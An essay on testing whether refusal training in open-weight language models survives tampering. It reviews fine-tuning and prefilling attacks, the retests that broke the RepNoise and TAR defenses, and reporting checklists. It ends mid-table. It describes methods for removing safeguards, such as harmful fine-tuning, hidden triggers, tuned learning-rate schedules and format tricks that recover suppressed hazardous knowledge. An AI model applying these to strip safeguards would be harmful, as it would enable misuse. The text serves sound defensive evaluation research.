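# Reporting checklists and shared attack harnesses for claims of durable AI safety

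## What a claim of durable safety asserts

Developers train large language models to decline dangerous requests. A claim of durable safety is a claim that this training will hold up against people who try to defeat it, including people who can alter the model itself. Several research groups have published methods meant to achieve this, and other groups have then broken some of them by slightly changing the original tests. These failures led to reporting checklists, which require authors to state what the attacker could do and how they scored the outcome, and shared attack harnesses, software packages that run the same attacks on every model. Whether either helps depends on exactly what someone is claiming when they call a safeguard durable.

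### Refusal training, open weights and tampering

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn a prompt into a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, and each update slightly changes the weights and therefore the model's behavior. In refusal training, developers fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or reward it for the kind of response human raters prefer. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) describe refusal training as the predominant industry safeguard against misuse, but one that a few more steps of fine-tuning can remove.

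That weakness matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter inputs and outputs, watch for misuse and withdraw a bad version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast two OpenAI releases in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. In April 2025 the company rolled back an update of GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b has had more than 3 million downloads a month, and OpenAI cannot recall any of the copies. Anyone who has a copy can also switch off any filter that came with it, so the remaining protection has to be in the weights.

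*Tampering* means any modification of a model's weights or internal activations (the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer). *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) uses this definition to distinguish tampering from attacks that change only the input. Fine-tuning is the best-studied form. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also lists steering, direct editing, pruning, quantization (storing the weights at lower precision), distillation, merging with other models and inserting backdoors. Qi, Wei and colleagues call a safeguard durable if nobody can remove it by modifying the weights, or if doing so is significantly harder than usual.

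### Prompts, harmful openings and changed weights

Papers in this area use "robust" for at least three properties. A model may resist adversarial prompts, meaning inputs written or computed to get past its refusals. It may behave safely even after a response has begun harmfully. Or it may resist tampering. Evidence for one of these properties is often wrongly read as evidence for another.

The least obvious of these properties concerns harmful openings. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight chat model from Meta, began 96.1% of its responses to 330 harmful requests with one of two stock phrases. The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful responses to 68.6% of those requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers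 supplied the opening words of a refusal. When they instead supplied the first 5 to 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained model continued with harmful content in 42% to 57% of cases.

To deepen the training, they fine-tuned the chat model on 256 examples in which a response starts out harmful and then switches to a refusal, mixed with ordinary data to keep the model useful. Then they attacked the original and fine-tuned models in several ways. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack produces a response that GPT-4, acting as judge, classifies as harmful.

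| What Qi and colleagues did to the model | ASR, original model | ASR, deepened model |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Supplied 40 tokens of a harmful answer | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Added a computer-optimized adversarial prompt | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |
| Fine-tuned in a hidden trigger, then used it | 90.9% | 80.0% |
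| Fine-tuned on harmless dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| Fine-tuned on harmless database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% |

Deepening nearly closed the gap it targeted and halved the success of optimized prompts, but it left the model open to fine-tuning on harmful data, as the researchers acknowledge. Resistance to fine-tuning does not ensure resistance to other attacks either. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested two defenses built to resist fine-tuning. Using attacks that involve no fine-tuning, they raised success rates from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

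The properties can still be related. *Model Tampering Attacks* reports that the success of some tampering attacks correlates with the success of input attacks held out from the comparison, so a result of one kind can be a useful warning about the other. But a correlation across models is a poor basis for a claim about one model trained specifically against one kind of attack. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures depth separately. It reports that a staged training method suppressed unsafe text at token positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method, and it presents this as an explanation of the model's better resistance to harmful openings, not of resistance to changed weights.

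### Accident and attack

The last two rows of the table describe people who mean no harm. Fine-tuning a chat model to summarize dialogues, for example, raises the share of harmful requests it answers from 1.5% in the original model to 23.4% as a side effect. Protecting these users is a different task from stopping an attacker and requires a different kind of evidence.

Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, trace the difference to two older engineering traditions. Safety work has mostly dealt with accidents, whose frequency an engineer can estimate with enough data. Security work deals with adversaries, who look for the weakest point and return to it. An attacker may trigger every time a failure that ordinary use would trigger once in a million times, so the frequency in ordinary use is very weak evidence of how secure the system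 is.

Both kinds of protection have value. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that many users will lack both the skill and the incentive to remove safeguards from an open-weight model, and names highly motivated malicious actors as the concern. Qi, Wei and colleagues likewise count protection against harmless fine-tuning as real progress, provided that authors say this is what they offer. The two kinds are easy to confuse. For the deepened Llama model, "safety persists through fine-tuning" fairly describes the 2.1% after training on dialogue summaries, but is badly misleading given the 55.2% after training on 100 harmful examples.

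### Durability as a maximum over attacks

For the worst case, the natural definition of durability is one minus the highest ASR that any permitted attack can reach:

$$D(M) = 1 - \max_{a \,\in\, \mathcal{A}(T, B, U)} \mathrm{ASR}_J(a, M)$$

Here $M$ is the released model, $J$ is the judge, and $\mathcal{A}(T,B,U)$ is the set of attacks that the threat model $T$ permits, that stay within the budget $B$, and that leave the model useful enough to satisfy a condition $U$. (Strictly, the maximum should be a supremum, since the set of attacks is infinite and may have no best member.) Durability is 1 if no permitted attack obtains anything the tester asked for, and 0 if some permitted attack obtains all of it.

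The maximum matters because an attacker needs only one attack that works. If a team tries twenty attacks, and nineteen fail on every request while one succeeds on every request, the mean ASR is only 5% but the durability is zero. Qi and colleagues criticize the original evaluation of TAR, one of the defenses they retested, for averaging its main results over all the attacks tried.

Every quantity in the formula is necessary. The threat model, for example, changes the durability figure for the same deepened Llama model. In the tests above, that figure is about 0.96 if the attacker may only supply the opening of a response, and 0.82 if the attacker may also use optimized prompts. It falls to 0.45 if the attacker may fine-tune the model on harmful examples, and to 0.20 if the fine-tuning uses hidden triggers (a variant with a gentler start to the training reached 83.6%, which lowers the figure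 to 0.16).

The threat model also includes who controls the training. In a separate experiment, Qi and colleagues changed the fine-tuning objective so that the first few tokens stayed close to the original model's, and fine-tuning on harmful examples then produced an ASR of 4.6% instead of 88.9%. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can impose this objective on its customers, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can train with a different one.

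The budget changes the answer just as much. When the same researchers fine-tuned the original chat model on 100 harmful examples, the ASR rose from 1.5% before training to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. A paper could therefore report a durability of 0.78 or 0.12 against this one attack, depending on whether it stopped at two updates or six. Casper and colleagues write that with enough fine-tuning on enough data, an attacker can undo the safeguards of any model, and that a defense can at most make the work onerous. A durability score measured at that extreme is uninformative, so a claim of durability that states no budget is either false or assumes one that the author has left out. With open weights, the attacker chooses the budget, because, as *A Few Steps Further* (2026) points out in explaining why defenses erode under continued training, the attacker sets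 the length of training after the release, when the defense can no longer change.

Other industries handle this by stating the limits in the claim. Qi, Wei and colleagues cite the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies only that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

The choice of judge also affects the measured durability, though less visibly. In the Llama experiments, GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. Counting 4s as well could only have raised the ASR, and so lowered the measured durability, even with the same model and attack. The choice of requests matters too. Against the original model, the same optimized prompts succeeded on 36.5% of one set of requests and 65.6% of another.

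Any definition of durable safety has to require that the model remain useful. Otherwise, as Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, a developer could obtain strong tamper resistance by overwriting the model with noise. Milder versions of this problem occur in practice. When Qi, Panda and colleagues extended their strictest constraint from the opening tokens to every token, harmful fine-tuning reached an attack success rate of only 0.5%, but customers' harmless fine-tuning stopped working too. After training on school mathematics problems, the model's accuracy on them was 2.1%, against 41.7% with ordinary fine-tuning. Attacks also have to preserve utility, because removing every refusal doesn't help an attacker if the model becomes incoherent. A tester therefore has to decide how much damage to allow before an attack stops counting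 as a success.

### Why experiments can refute the claim but not prove it

Nobody can compute the maximum in the definition, so a tester runs a finite set of attacks and takes the highest ASR among them. This can't exceed the true maximum. The measured durability is therefore an upper limit on the real durability, leaving aside sampling error and mistakes by the judge. Running more attacks lowers that limit only if one of them achieves a higher ASR than the previous highest.

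Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, analyzed this for image classifiers, where an attacker alters a picture slightly to make the program mislabel it. They defined the true risk as the loss on the worst permitted alteration, and called the gap between that and the loss under a particular attack the model's *obscurity* to the attack. Unlike an ordinary test score, which is an unbiased estimate of average performance, a score against a chosen attack is always biased toward making the model look safer, and the size of the bias can't be determined from the score alone. The gap can be very large. Two defenses had each kept 75% accuracy under the earlier style of attack, but with a different search method they reduced one to below 10% and the other to 0%.

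This asymmetry applies only to worst-case claims. To test the claim that harmless fine-tuning rarely weakens a model, researchers can sample harmless datasets, fine-tune on each and report a rate with an error bar. The sample has to resemble what users really do, which is hard to ensure. A worst-case claim over a short, complete list of attacks is also testable, by running the whole list. But experiments cannot establish that no attack works across a space as large as all possible weight changes. Failed attacks give grounds for confidence, especially when capable people designed them against the particular defense, but they do not establish a bound.

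A mathematical proof could in principle supply the bound. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, state what it would have to show. They turn the question around: instead of fixing the budget and asking for the highest ASR, they fix a level of success and ask how many updates the fastest attack needs to get there,

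$$\tau_{\mathfrak{A}}^{\epsilon}(\theta) = \inf_{A \in \mathfrak{A}} \tau^{\epsilon}(\theta; A),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the released weights, $\mathfrak{A}$ for the family of permitted attacks and $\epsilon$ for the loss on harmful data that counts as success. A certificate is a proven lower limit on this number. If the family contains one attack, the certificate is relative to that attack. To deserve the name robust, it has to hold for every attack in a larger family.

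The paper shows that removing the harmful information from a model, once a hoped-for route to such a certificate, cannot guarantee durable safety in general. Its counterexample is a model that contains no information about the harmful task, in the sense of zero mutual information, but still learns the task in a single update. Durable safety depends on how the model changes under training, which its information content doesn't determine.

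Rosati and colleagues also ran an experiment on real models from Deep Ignorance, a family of 6.9-billion-parameter models that includes one trained on data filtered to exclude hazardous biology and one trained without the filter. After 293 updates of an attack, the filtered model reached 58.5% accuracy on the attack's training questions and the unfiltered one 68.9%, so filtering appeared to increase resistance. The researchers then rescaled some of the filtered model's weights without changing its outputs. The same attack, with no extra data or training updates, reached 69.3%, which eliminated the measured advantage. These figures are averages over three runs with spreads of a few points, and the researchers limit their conclusion to those runs and that attack budget.

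Checklists and harnesses both address the gap between the attacks that have been tried and the attacks that could be tried. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) provides a checklist for defenses against adversarial inputs. Such a checklist is meant to make authors write down the threat model, budget, judge and utility condition, so that readers know which worst case a paper has estimated and can look for what it missed. A harness such as *TamperBench* (2026), which ran nine kinds of tampering on 21 models, is meant to hold those conditions constant across models and to make a serious search for the worst case easy enough that authors will run it.

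## Two durability results that changed when they were retested

A published durability figure is an upper limit that later attacks may lower. In December 2024, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, by Qi and colleagues at Princeton and Google, retested two defenses, Representation Noising (RepNoise) and Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). The researchers repeated the original attacks on the publicly released models with small changes, and much of the reported protection disappeared. They chose these defenses because the team behind each one had defined a threat model and stated where its defense would fail. They mostly stayed within those threat models, which cover only fine-tuning, and consulted both teams to confirm that they had rebuilt the experiments correctly.

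### How the two defenses work

Both defenses scramble the model's internal representations of harmful material, so that fine-tuning will have little to build on. Domenic Rosati and colleagues, who published RepNoise in 2024, started from Llama-2-7B-Chat and trained it to minimize

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} - \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}}.$$

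A loss measures how badly a model does at a task, usually predicting text. The first term keeps the model good at ordinary text. The second has a minus sign, so training makes the model worse at predicting answers to harmful questions. The third measures how far the representations of harmful examples are from random noise, and minimizing it pushes them toward noise at every layer. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the terms. The paper reported that after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, the model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions. It acknowledged that a high learning rate (the size of each update) could break the defense, and its main results cover three moderate rates.

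TAR, by Tamirisa and colleagues, mainly targets dangerous knowledge. A version for refusals produced only small gains, and Qi and colleagues did not retest it. TAR's evaluation measures knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions test expert knowledge close to hazardous facts but avoid the facts themselves. Random guessing scores 25%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model the TAR team protected, scores about 70% on the biosecurity questions before protection.

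The training has two stages. The first pushes the representation of each token of hazardous text toward a random vector, while continued training on other text preserves the model's ordinary abilities. This stage alone brings biosecurity accuracy down to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks then bring it back to 61.6% on average. The second stage therefore rehearses attacks. It looks for weights $\theta$ that minimize

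$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

where $a(\theta)$ is the model after a simulated fine-tuning attack of up to 64 updates, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is low when that attack has failed, and the two $\lambda$ constants weigh resistance against ordinary ability. In each of 750 rounds, the procedure attacks a copy of the model and then adjusts the original so that the next attack will do worse.

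The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ mattered. An earlier method rewarded a high prediction loss for the attacker. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the attacker's loss spiked in the first few updates and then stayed low, so the attack soon succeeded. They instead rewarded entropy, which is highest when the attacked model spreads its predictions evenly over all possible next tokens. In their simulations, this held for the whole attack.

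The first version of the TAR paper claimed that attackers could not remove the safeguard "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". It tested 28 attacks, most of them fine-tuning with different settings, and reported that the safeguard resisted up to 5,000 steps. Average biosecurity accuracy after attack was 31.3%, compared with 57% to 60% for four other methods.

### The same attacks in a different order

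Qi and colleagues first retested RepNoise with the original model, code, data, attack settings and harmfulness classifier, changing only the order of the attacker's training examples. The original code presented the examples in a fixed order and always chose the most likely next token when generating answers, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, shuffling the examples with a different random seed (the starting number that determines the shuffle) each time. At the two higher learning rates, the most successful of the five runs made the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat after the same attack.

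They also reran three of the original attacks on TAR five times each. The TAR team had reported that two of these failed completely and that the third raised biosecurity accuracy to about 45%. The best rerun of each attack exceeded 60%, close to the model's accuracy before TAR.

The published figures for both defenses fell within the range of the reruns, and the RepNoise code reproduced the reported results with shuffling switched off. The original numbers were therefore real outcomes of single runs, and the mistake was to infer durability from them. One failed run shows only that an attack can fail, but a durable defense must make it fail every time, because the attacker can choose the seed and discard failed attempts.

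The TAR team had intended to shuffle the data. Tamirisa and colleagues later traced the problem to a data-loading tool that replaced their random seeds with its own default. The test attacks therefore repeated only data orders from the defense's training, which made the test easier than the team realized.

### The training code and the learning-rate schedule

Qi and colleagues then replaced each team's own training code with a widely used fine-tuning tool from Hugging Face. Attacks on TAR became generally more stable. Attacks on RepNoise became stronger and more consistent, and the defended model was as vulnerable as the undefended one.

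A flaw in the RepNoise code probably explains part of this. When it simulated an attacker, the code trained the model to predict every token of an example, including the question and the padding (filler that brings examples to equal length). The replacement code trained it only on the answer. Training on padding probably weakens the attack, which makes the defense look stronger. The comparison doesn't fully isolate this flaw, though. The main text lists only the training tool as different, but according to the appendix, the new runs also sampled the model's answers at random, while the earlier ones always took the likeliest token.

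In the original evaluation, 75.3% of the questions in the RepNoise test set also appeared in the data used to train the defense and run the attack. Qi and colleagues built new sets with no overlap (4,986 attack examples and 699 test questions) and again found no significant difference between the defended and undefended models after attack. The overlap was therefore a fault in the original evaluation, but it doesn't explain why the retest came out differently.

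For TAR, the most informative change was to how the learning rate varies during an attack. Fine-tuning often begins with a warm-up, in which the rate rises gradually. One of the original attacks used a short warm-up and then a constant rate, and its results were erratic, with occasional failures. The retesters lengthened the warm-up and let the rate decline afterwards, and this attack consistently recovered most of the lost accuracy. It needed about the same amount of computation as the original, so more computation doesn't explain the difference.

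Qi and colleagues arrived at this schedule by studying why some of the original attacks failed. In those attacks, the loss jumped during the first few updates because the gradients, which set the direction and size of each update, were extremely large. They suspect that the oversized updates damaged the model's performance, and that TAR's protection may depend on this instability. Using smaller updates at the start removed most of the jump, and the loss then fell smoothly toward zero.

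If they are right, the defense relied on something close to the early explosion that the entropy objective was supposed to replace. Tamirisa and colleagues themselves report a limitation that fits this reading. Whenever TAR kept the hazardous score low after an attack, the model's score on ordinary subjects was also low. They consider this acceptable because keeping the model useful is the attacker's responsibility. But we would also expect this result if the attacks had failed by damaging the whole model, which a more careful attacker can avoid.

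In another case, the original paper already contained evidence of the weakness. Its tests showed that low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original weights fixed, largely broke TAR. But only 2 of the 28 adversaries used it, while 20 were variations of fine-tuning on a single dataset. The main table gave the mean over all 28, so the attack that worked best had little effect on the headline figure.

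### Knowledge that was still in the model

One of the findings required no fine-tuning. The standard WMDP procedure gives the model a bare question and counts as its answer whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model rates as the most likely next token. Scored this way, TAR's first public biosecurity model got 24.0%, slightly below chance. Qi and colleagues put the same questions into Llama 3's official chat format. The model then tended to answer in free text, so they had GPT-4o, and separately human readers, identify which option it had chosen. Accuracy was consistently above 45%.

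The TAR model's accuracy rose from 24.0% to 39.8% even when the retesters kept the bare question and the letter-based scoring and only added the marker that normally opens a text. The same change raised the undefended model's accuracy only from 71.1% to 73.2%. So the original score had partly measured the TAR model's sensitivity to the format of the question, and some of the knowledge that TAR was supposed to remove was available to anyone who asked differently.

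Tamirisa and colleagues found the cause in their training data. The instructions meant to preserve ordinary abilities contained a significant amount of the biology the model was supposed to lose. They cleaned the data, retrained with the same method and released a second model. Qi and colleagues confirmed that this model scores between 24% and 28% on letter-based scoring in all four formats they tried, and that its score no longer rises when GPT-4o or a human reads the answers. At the TAR team's request, Qi and colleagues used the corrected model for the fine-tuning tests described above, so the contamination did not cause its failures there.

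But even the corrected model seems to have kept much of the knowledge. Qi and colleagues argue that if training has removed information from a model, fine-tuning on data without that information shouldn't bring it back. They fine-tuned the second TAR model on its retain set, text covering knowledge the defense was supposed to preserve, and biosecurity accuracy largely recovered. For RepNoise, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples was enough to restore much of the model's tendency to answer harmful questions.

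For TAR, this argument depends on the retain set containing no hazardous biology, which isn't certain. The TAR team used another language model to sort biology-related text into text to forget and text to keep, and some of it may have been sorted wrongly. But in some runs, fine-tuning on the same biology text also restored accuracy on the chemical security and cybersecurity questions. Biology text seems unlikely to have taught the model cybersecurity, so I read these results, together, as better evidence that the knowledge was suppressed than that it was relearned.

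### Costs that the first tests missed

The TAR paper measured the ordinary abilities of its knowledge-restricted models with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and reported a loss of about ten percentage points. Qi and colleagues ran a wider set of tests, and the table gives the results as percentages. The last two rows show the share of harmful requests the model answered, so lower is better.

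| Test | Before TAR | First TAR model | Second TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Difficult reasoning tasks (BBH) | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

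The retesters tried two prompt formats and reported the better result for each test, so these figures lean in TAR's favor. The first row probably differs from the next three because of how MMLU is scored. As with WMDP, the tester only checks which letter the model rates highest, so a model can score 55% without writing a sentence. The other three tests require written answers, and the TAR models often produced strings of unrelated words and code fragments.

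In the last two rows, training the model to lose one kind of dangerous knowledge made it more willing to answer harmful requests in general, possibly because the new training weakened the earlier refusal training.

Hazardous knowledge was better hidden in the second TAR model, which corrected the first, but the model often answered basic biology questions with nonsense. Qi and colleagues asked the original model and both TAR models 100 harmless biology questions, such as "What is microbiology?". They measured the fluency of the answers by their perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for another language model (here GPT-2) to predict. The average perplexity was 3.8 for the original model, 5.0 for the first TAR model and 16.4 for the second.

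### Narrower claims

Tamirisa and colleagues reproduced the variation between runs at 1,000 updates and revised their paper. With the shuffling corrected, they found that the defense held consistently for about 500 updates and became unpredictable after that. In the version published at ICLR in 2025, they claim resistance to hundreds of steps instead of thousands. The number of adversaries is now 26, down from 28, and average biosecurity accuracy after attack is 35.2%, compared with 61% to 66% for the four other methods.

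Qi and colleagues ran their attacks on TAR for 1,000 updates, so their results refute the original claim but do not directly test the revised one. But the revised list of 26 attacks omits the gentler learning-rate schedule that had worked reliably, and the main result is still an average. Neither paper tests whether TAR withstands that schedule for 500 updates.

The retesters credit both defenses as early attempts at a hard problem, and say that the methods may still make attacks harder in some cases and that later versions may do better. There is also some evidence for a more modest use of TAR. In the TAR paper, fine-tuning the second biosecurity model on economics texts raised its accuracy on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7%, but raised its biosecurity accuracy only from 28.1% to 30.1%. This supports a claim about one kind of harmless fine-tuning, but not about harmless fine-tuning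 in general, given the result with the retain set.

Qi and colleagues recommend limited claims of this sort. They advise authors to state whether a defense protects against harmless changes, a specified set of attacks or any attack at all, and to test the defense thoroughly within that scope, using attacks designed against it. If the defense fails within that scope, authors should narrow the claim to what it can reliably withstand. For TAR, that would have meant either excluding low-rank adaptation from the threat model or reporting it as a successful attack.

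## What reporting checklists ask for and whether authors follow them

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for people who defend image classifiers, containing much the same advice that Qi and colleagues later drew from their retests. At the time, researchers, including several of the checklist's nine authors, were breaking most new defenses soon after publication. Carlini and colleagues included each item because they knew of several failed evaluations in which following it would have revealed the flaw.

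### The 2019 checklist

The checklist has three tiers. The first covers flaws that can invalidate any claim of robustness. Authors should:

- state a precise threat model, with the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities;
- run adaptive attacks on the whole defended system;
- release the source code and the trained model;
- report the model's accuracy when nobody is attacking it;
- run sanity tests on the attack results;
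- plot attack success against the attacker's budget;
- confirm that the adaptive attacks do better than any others;
- describe every attack, with all its settings.

The second tier contains checks that matter for many defenses but not all. Authors should try substantially different attacks, include some that don't use the model's gradients, and confirm that each attack has converged, meaning that running it longer would not help. The third tier is for special cases and includes proving a bound where the mathematics allows it, removing parts of the defense to see which ones matter, and trying any new attack on defenses that others have already broken.

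The sanity tests check relations that must hold if an attack is working. An attack with many steps should beat one with a single step, a larger budget should never lower the success rate, and an attacker who can see inside the model should do at least as well as one who can't. If any of these fails, the attack is probably faulty, and its low success rate is not evidence that the defense works.

One item from the third tier goes further than the definition of durability given earlier, which takes the highest ASR that any single attack reaches. Carlini and colleagues want authors to pick the best attack separately for each example. For $n$ harmful requests this gives

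$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{per-example}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{a}\, s(a, x_i),$$

where $s(a, x_i)$ is 1 if attack $a$ succeeds on request $x_i$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose that one attack succeeds on half of the requests and another succeeds on the other half. The best single attack has an ASR of 50%, but the per-example rate is 100%. The stricter figure suits open-weight models, because someone who has downloaded a model can keep several altered copies and put each request to all of them.

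The authors warned that the items are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They thought some completely ineffective defenses would likely satisfy every item, and they knew that some of the strongest defenses of 2019 did not. They asked readers not to use the list to decide whether an evaluation was good enough, and its first item is an instruction not to follow the list mindlessly. They expected the common mistakes to change and planned to keep updating the list.

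### Which items apply to changed weights

Carlini and colleagues wrote about attackers who change a model's input. They mention attackers who flip bits in the weights or plant a backdoor only to say that defenses against adversarial inputs don't cover them. Much of their checklist still applies to tampering, though some items need adjusting.

The threat model is the checklist item in "On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" that applies most easily to claims of durable AI safety. The paper argues that without a threat model, a claim is often either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. "This model resists fine-tuning" is trivially easy to refute if no attack budget is given, while "This model is harder to misuse" is nearly impossible to refute because it's unclear which experiment would contradict it. The paper also asks researchers to assume that the attacker knows how the defense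 works. A defender may keep a small secret, such as a key, if it is easy to replace and impossible to extract. A secret inside downloadable weights fails at least the first condition, because the developer can't replace it in copies people already have.

The demand for adaptive attacks also applies here. Researchers tuned the default settings of existing attacks on existing defenses, so these attacks can fail against a new defense for reasons unrelated to its strength. Evaluators need to find out why an attack fails and change it accordingly, as Qi and colleagues did when they slowed the start of training in their attack on TAR.

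For tampering attacks, the plot of success against budget needs a new horizontal axis, which could show training updates, examples or computation instead of how much the attacker may alter an image. Carlini and colleagues want the curve to continue until the attack always succeeds. With no limit on alteration, an attacker can replace the image with one of something else, so an unlimited attack that still fails must contain a mistake. Nearly the same is true of fine-tuning, so if the curve stays flat over thousands of updates, authors should suspect the attack before they credit the defense.

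Further fine-tuning can damage a model until its answers are useless, whereas allowing larger changes to an image can't make the best attack worse. An attacker would keep the best intermediate copy of the model, so a tampering curve should show the best result reached by each point.

The convergence test is harder to apply to tampering. The recommendation is to double the number of steps and check that the attack's success does not rise, on the grounds that few reasonable threat models allow an attacker 100 steps but not 1,000. This works for images because the threat model limits how much the image can be altered, not how long the attacker can search. Threat models for tampering often limit the number of steps. TAR's revised claim covers hundreds of updates, so a test with many times more would fall outside it. But the tester can still double the search by trying twice as many learning rates,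 schedules and random seeds within the same number of updates. If the highest ASR is still rising as the search widens, the reported figure is not yet a good estimate of the worst case.

Releasing the trained model matters at least as much for defenses against tampering as for image defenses. In one earlier re-evaluation of image defenses, the researchers spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses as attacking them. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask authors to release their trained model. They ask for the exact model evaluated in the paper, because tests on a different one may not be comparable. This should be the easiest item to satisfy for an open-weight defense, since the claim is about weights that anyone can download.

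Several smaller checklist items also apply with little change. The equivalent of accuracy without an attack is performance on harmless tasks. Running the same attack on an undefended copy of the model shows whether the attack works at all. The advice not to test only with attacks used in training applies directly to methods that train against simulated attacks, such as TAR.

The distance bound used for images does not carry over to weight tampering. The usual threat model for images lets the attacker change each pixel by at most a small amount, on the assumption that this leaves the picture's content the same. Weights have no comparable measure, because two sets of weights can differ and still behave identically, as the rescaling experiment by Rosati and colleagues showed. Checks built for the image setting, such as random noise of the permitted size, rotations and shifts, have no direct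 use either. For tampering, the attack budget and the requirement that the model stay useful must replace the distance bound.

The checklist also has no item on the judge, which is needed to decide whether generated text is harmful. Image classification doesn't need a judge because each test image comes with a correct label, so anyone can see whether the classifier got it wrong.

### What later proposals add

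Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) provide guidelines that fill this gap in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*. They divide an evaluation of adversarial prompts into the test requests, the attack and the scoring, and measure how much several of the problems they describe change the result.

Most of the datasets contain only 100 to 500 harmful requests, and some papers use as few as 40. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Beyer and colleagues recommend running the whole dataset and reporting the uncertainty. Some papers use their own subsets, often without explaining how they were chosen, which saves computation but means other researchers have to rerun the comparisons.

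They also show how much results depend on details that many papers leave out. They ran one prompt-optimizing attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in several versions, each a reasonable choice for a careful researcher. The ASR ranged from 71% to 85% depending on the chat template (the markers that separate the user's text from the model's), the rule for excluding unusable tokens and the numerical precision of the weights. It was 47% without a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. In another experiment, mishandling a single whitespace token reduced the attack's success by 28%. The researchers calculate that some of the differences of a few points could be due to chance, because the set of requests was small. The larger differences are big enough that a paper might credit them to a new defense.

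Their other recommendations concern fair comparison. Authors should compare attacks at equal budgets or equal success rates and report how often a defended model refuses harmless requests. They should separate attacks that get one attempt from attacks that get many, because each extra attempt gives the judge another chance to mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one. They should also check about 100 outputs by hand and use more than one judge, since two common judges differed by up to 25% on some attacks.

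Beyer and colleagues discuss objections to their own position. One is that small datasets make research cheaper and faster, and that a large effect shows up even with 50 requests. Another is that image generation improved rapidly while researchers were criticizing its standard metrics. These objections are a reasonable defense of imperfect measurement when the aim is to find which of two methods is better on average. The defense is weaker for claims of durability, because a single successful permitted attack refutes such a claim, so measurement errors don't average out.

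Hong, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of prompt attacks and defenses, propose recording the threat model in a machine-readable profile, a file with named fields. Software can run an evaluation from the file, and readers can see which fields are empty. The profile lists the attacker's goal, level of access, capabilities (such as the number of queries allowed), need to avoid detection, pattern of interaction, and limits on tokens, computation, time or money. It also lists the defender's goal, where in the system the defense acts, whether it knows the attack in advance, whether it adapts, and what resources it may use. Their evaluation platform logs the model, attack, defense, dataset and judge for every result. They treat two results as directly comparable only if all five match, including their settings.

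While these proposals deal with prompts, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) is about open-weight models. It describes an attacker by six attributes, each divided into tiers, and works through two complete profiles, one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one for offensive cyber operations. An evaluator who is unsure can enter a range of tiers, such as the first three tiers of the time attribute for an attacker with a month or less.

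A profile is meant to fix the design of an evaluation in advance. A developer who has committed to testing against an attacker who has a month can't easily justify stopping after one afternoon of fine-tuning. But somebody still has to convert the month into a number of training runs and settings, which leaves room for assumptions that favor the developer.

The table compares the three lists that cover the whole of an evaluation.

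| Item | Carlini and colleagues | Beyer and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
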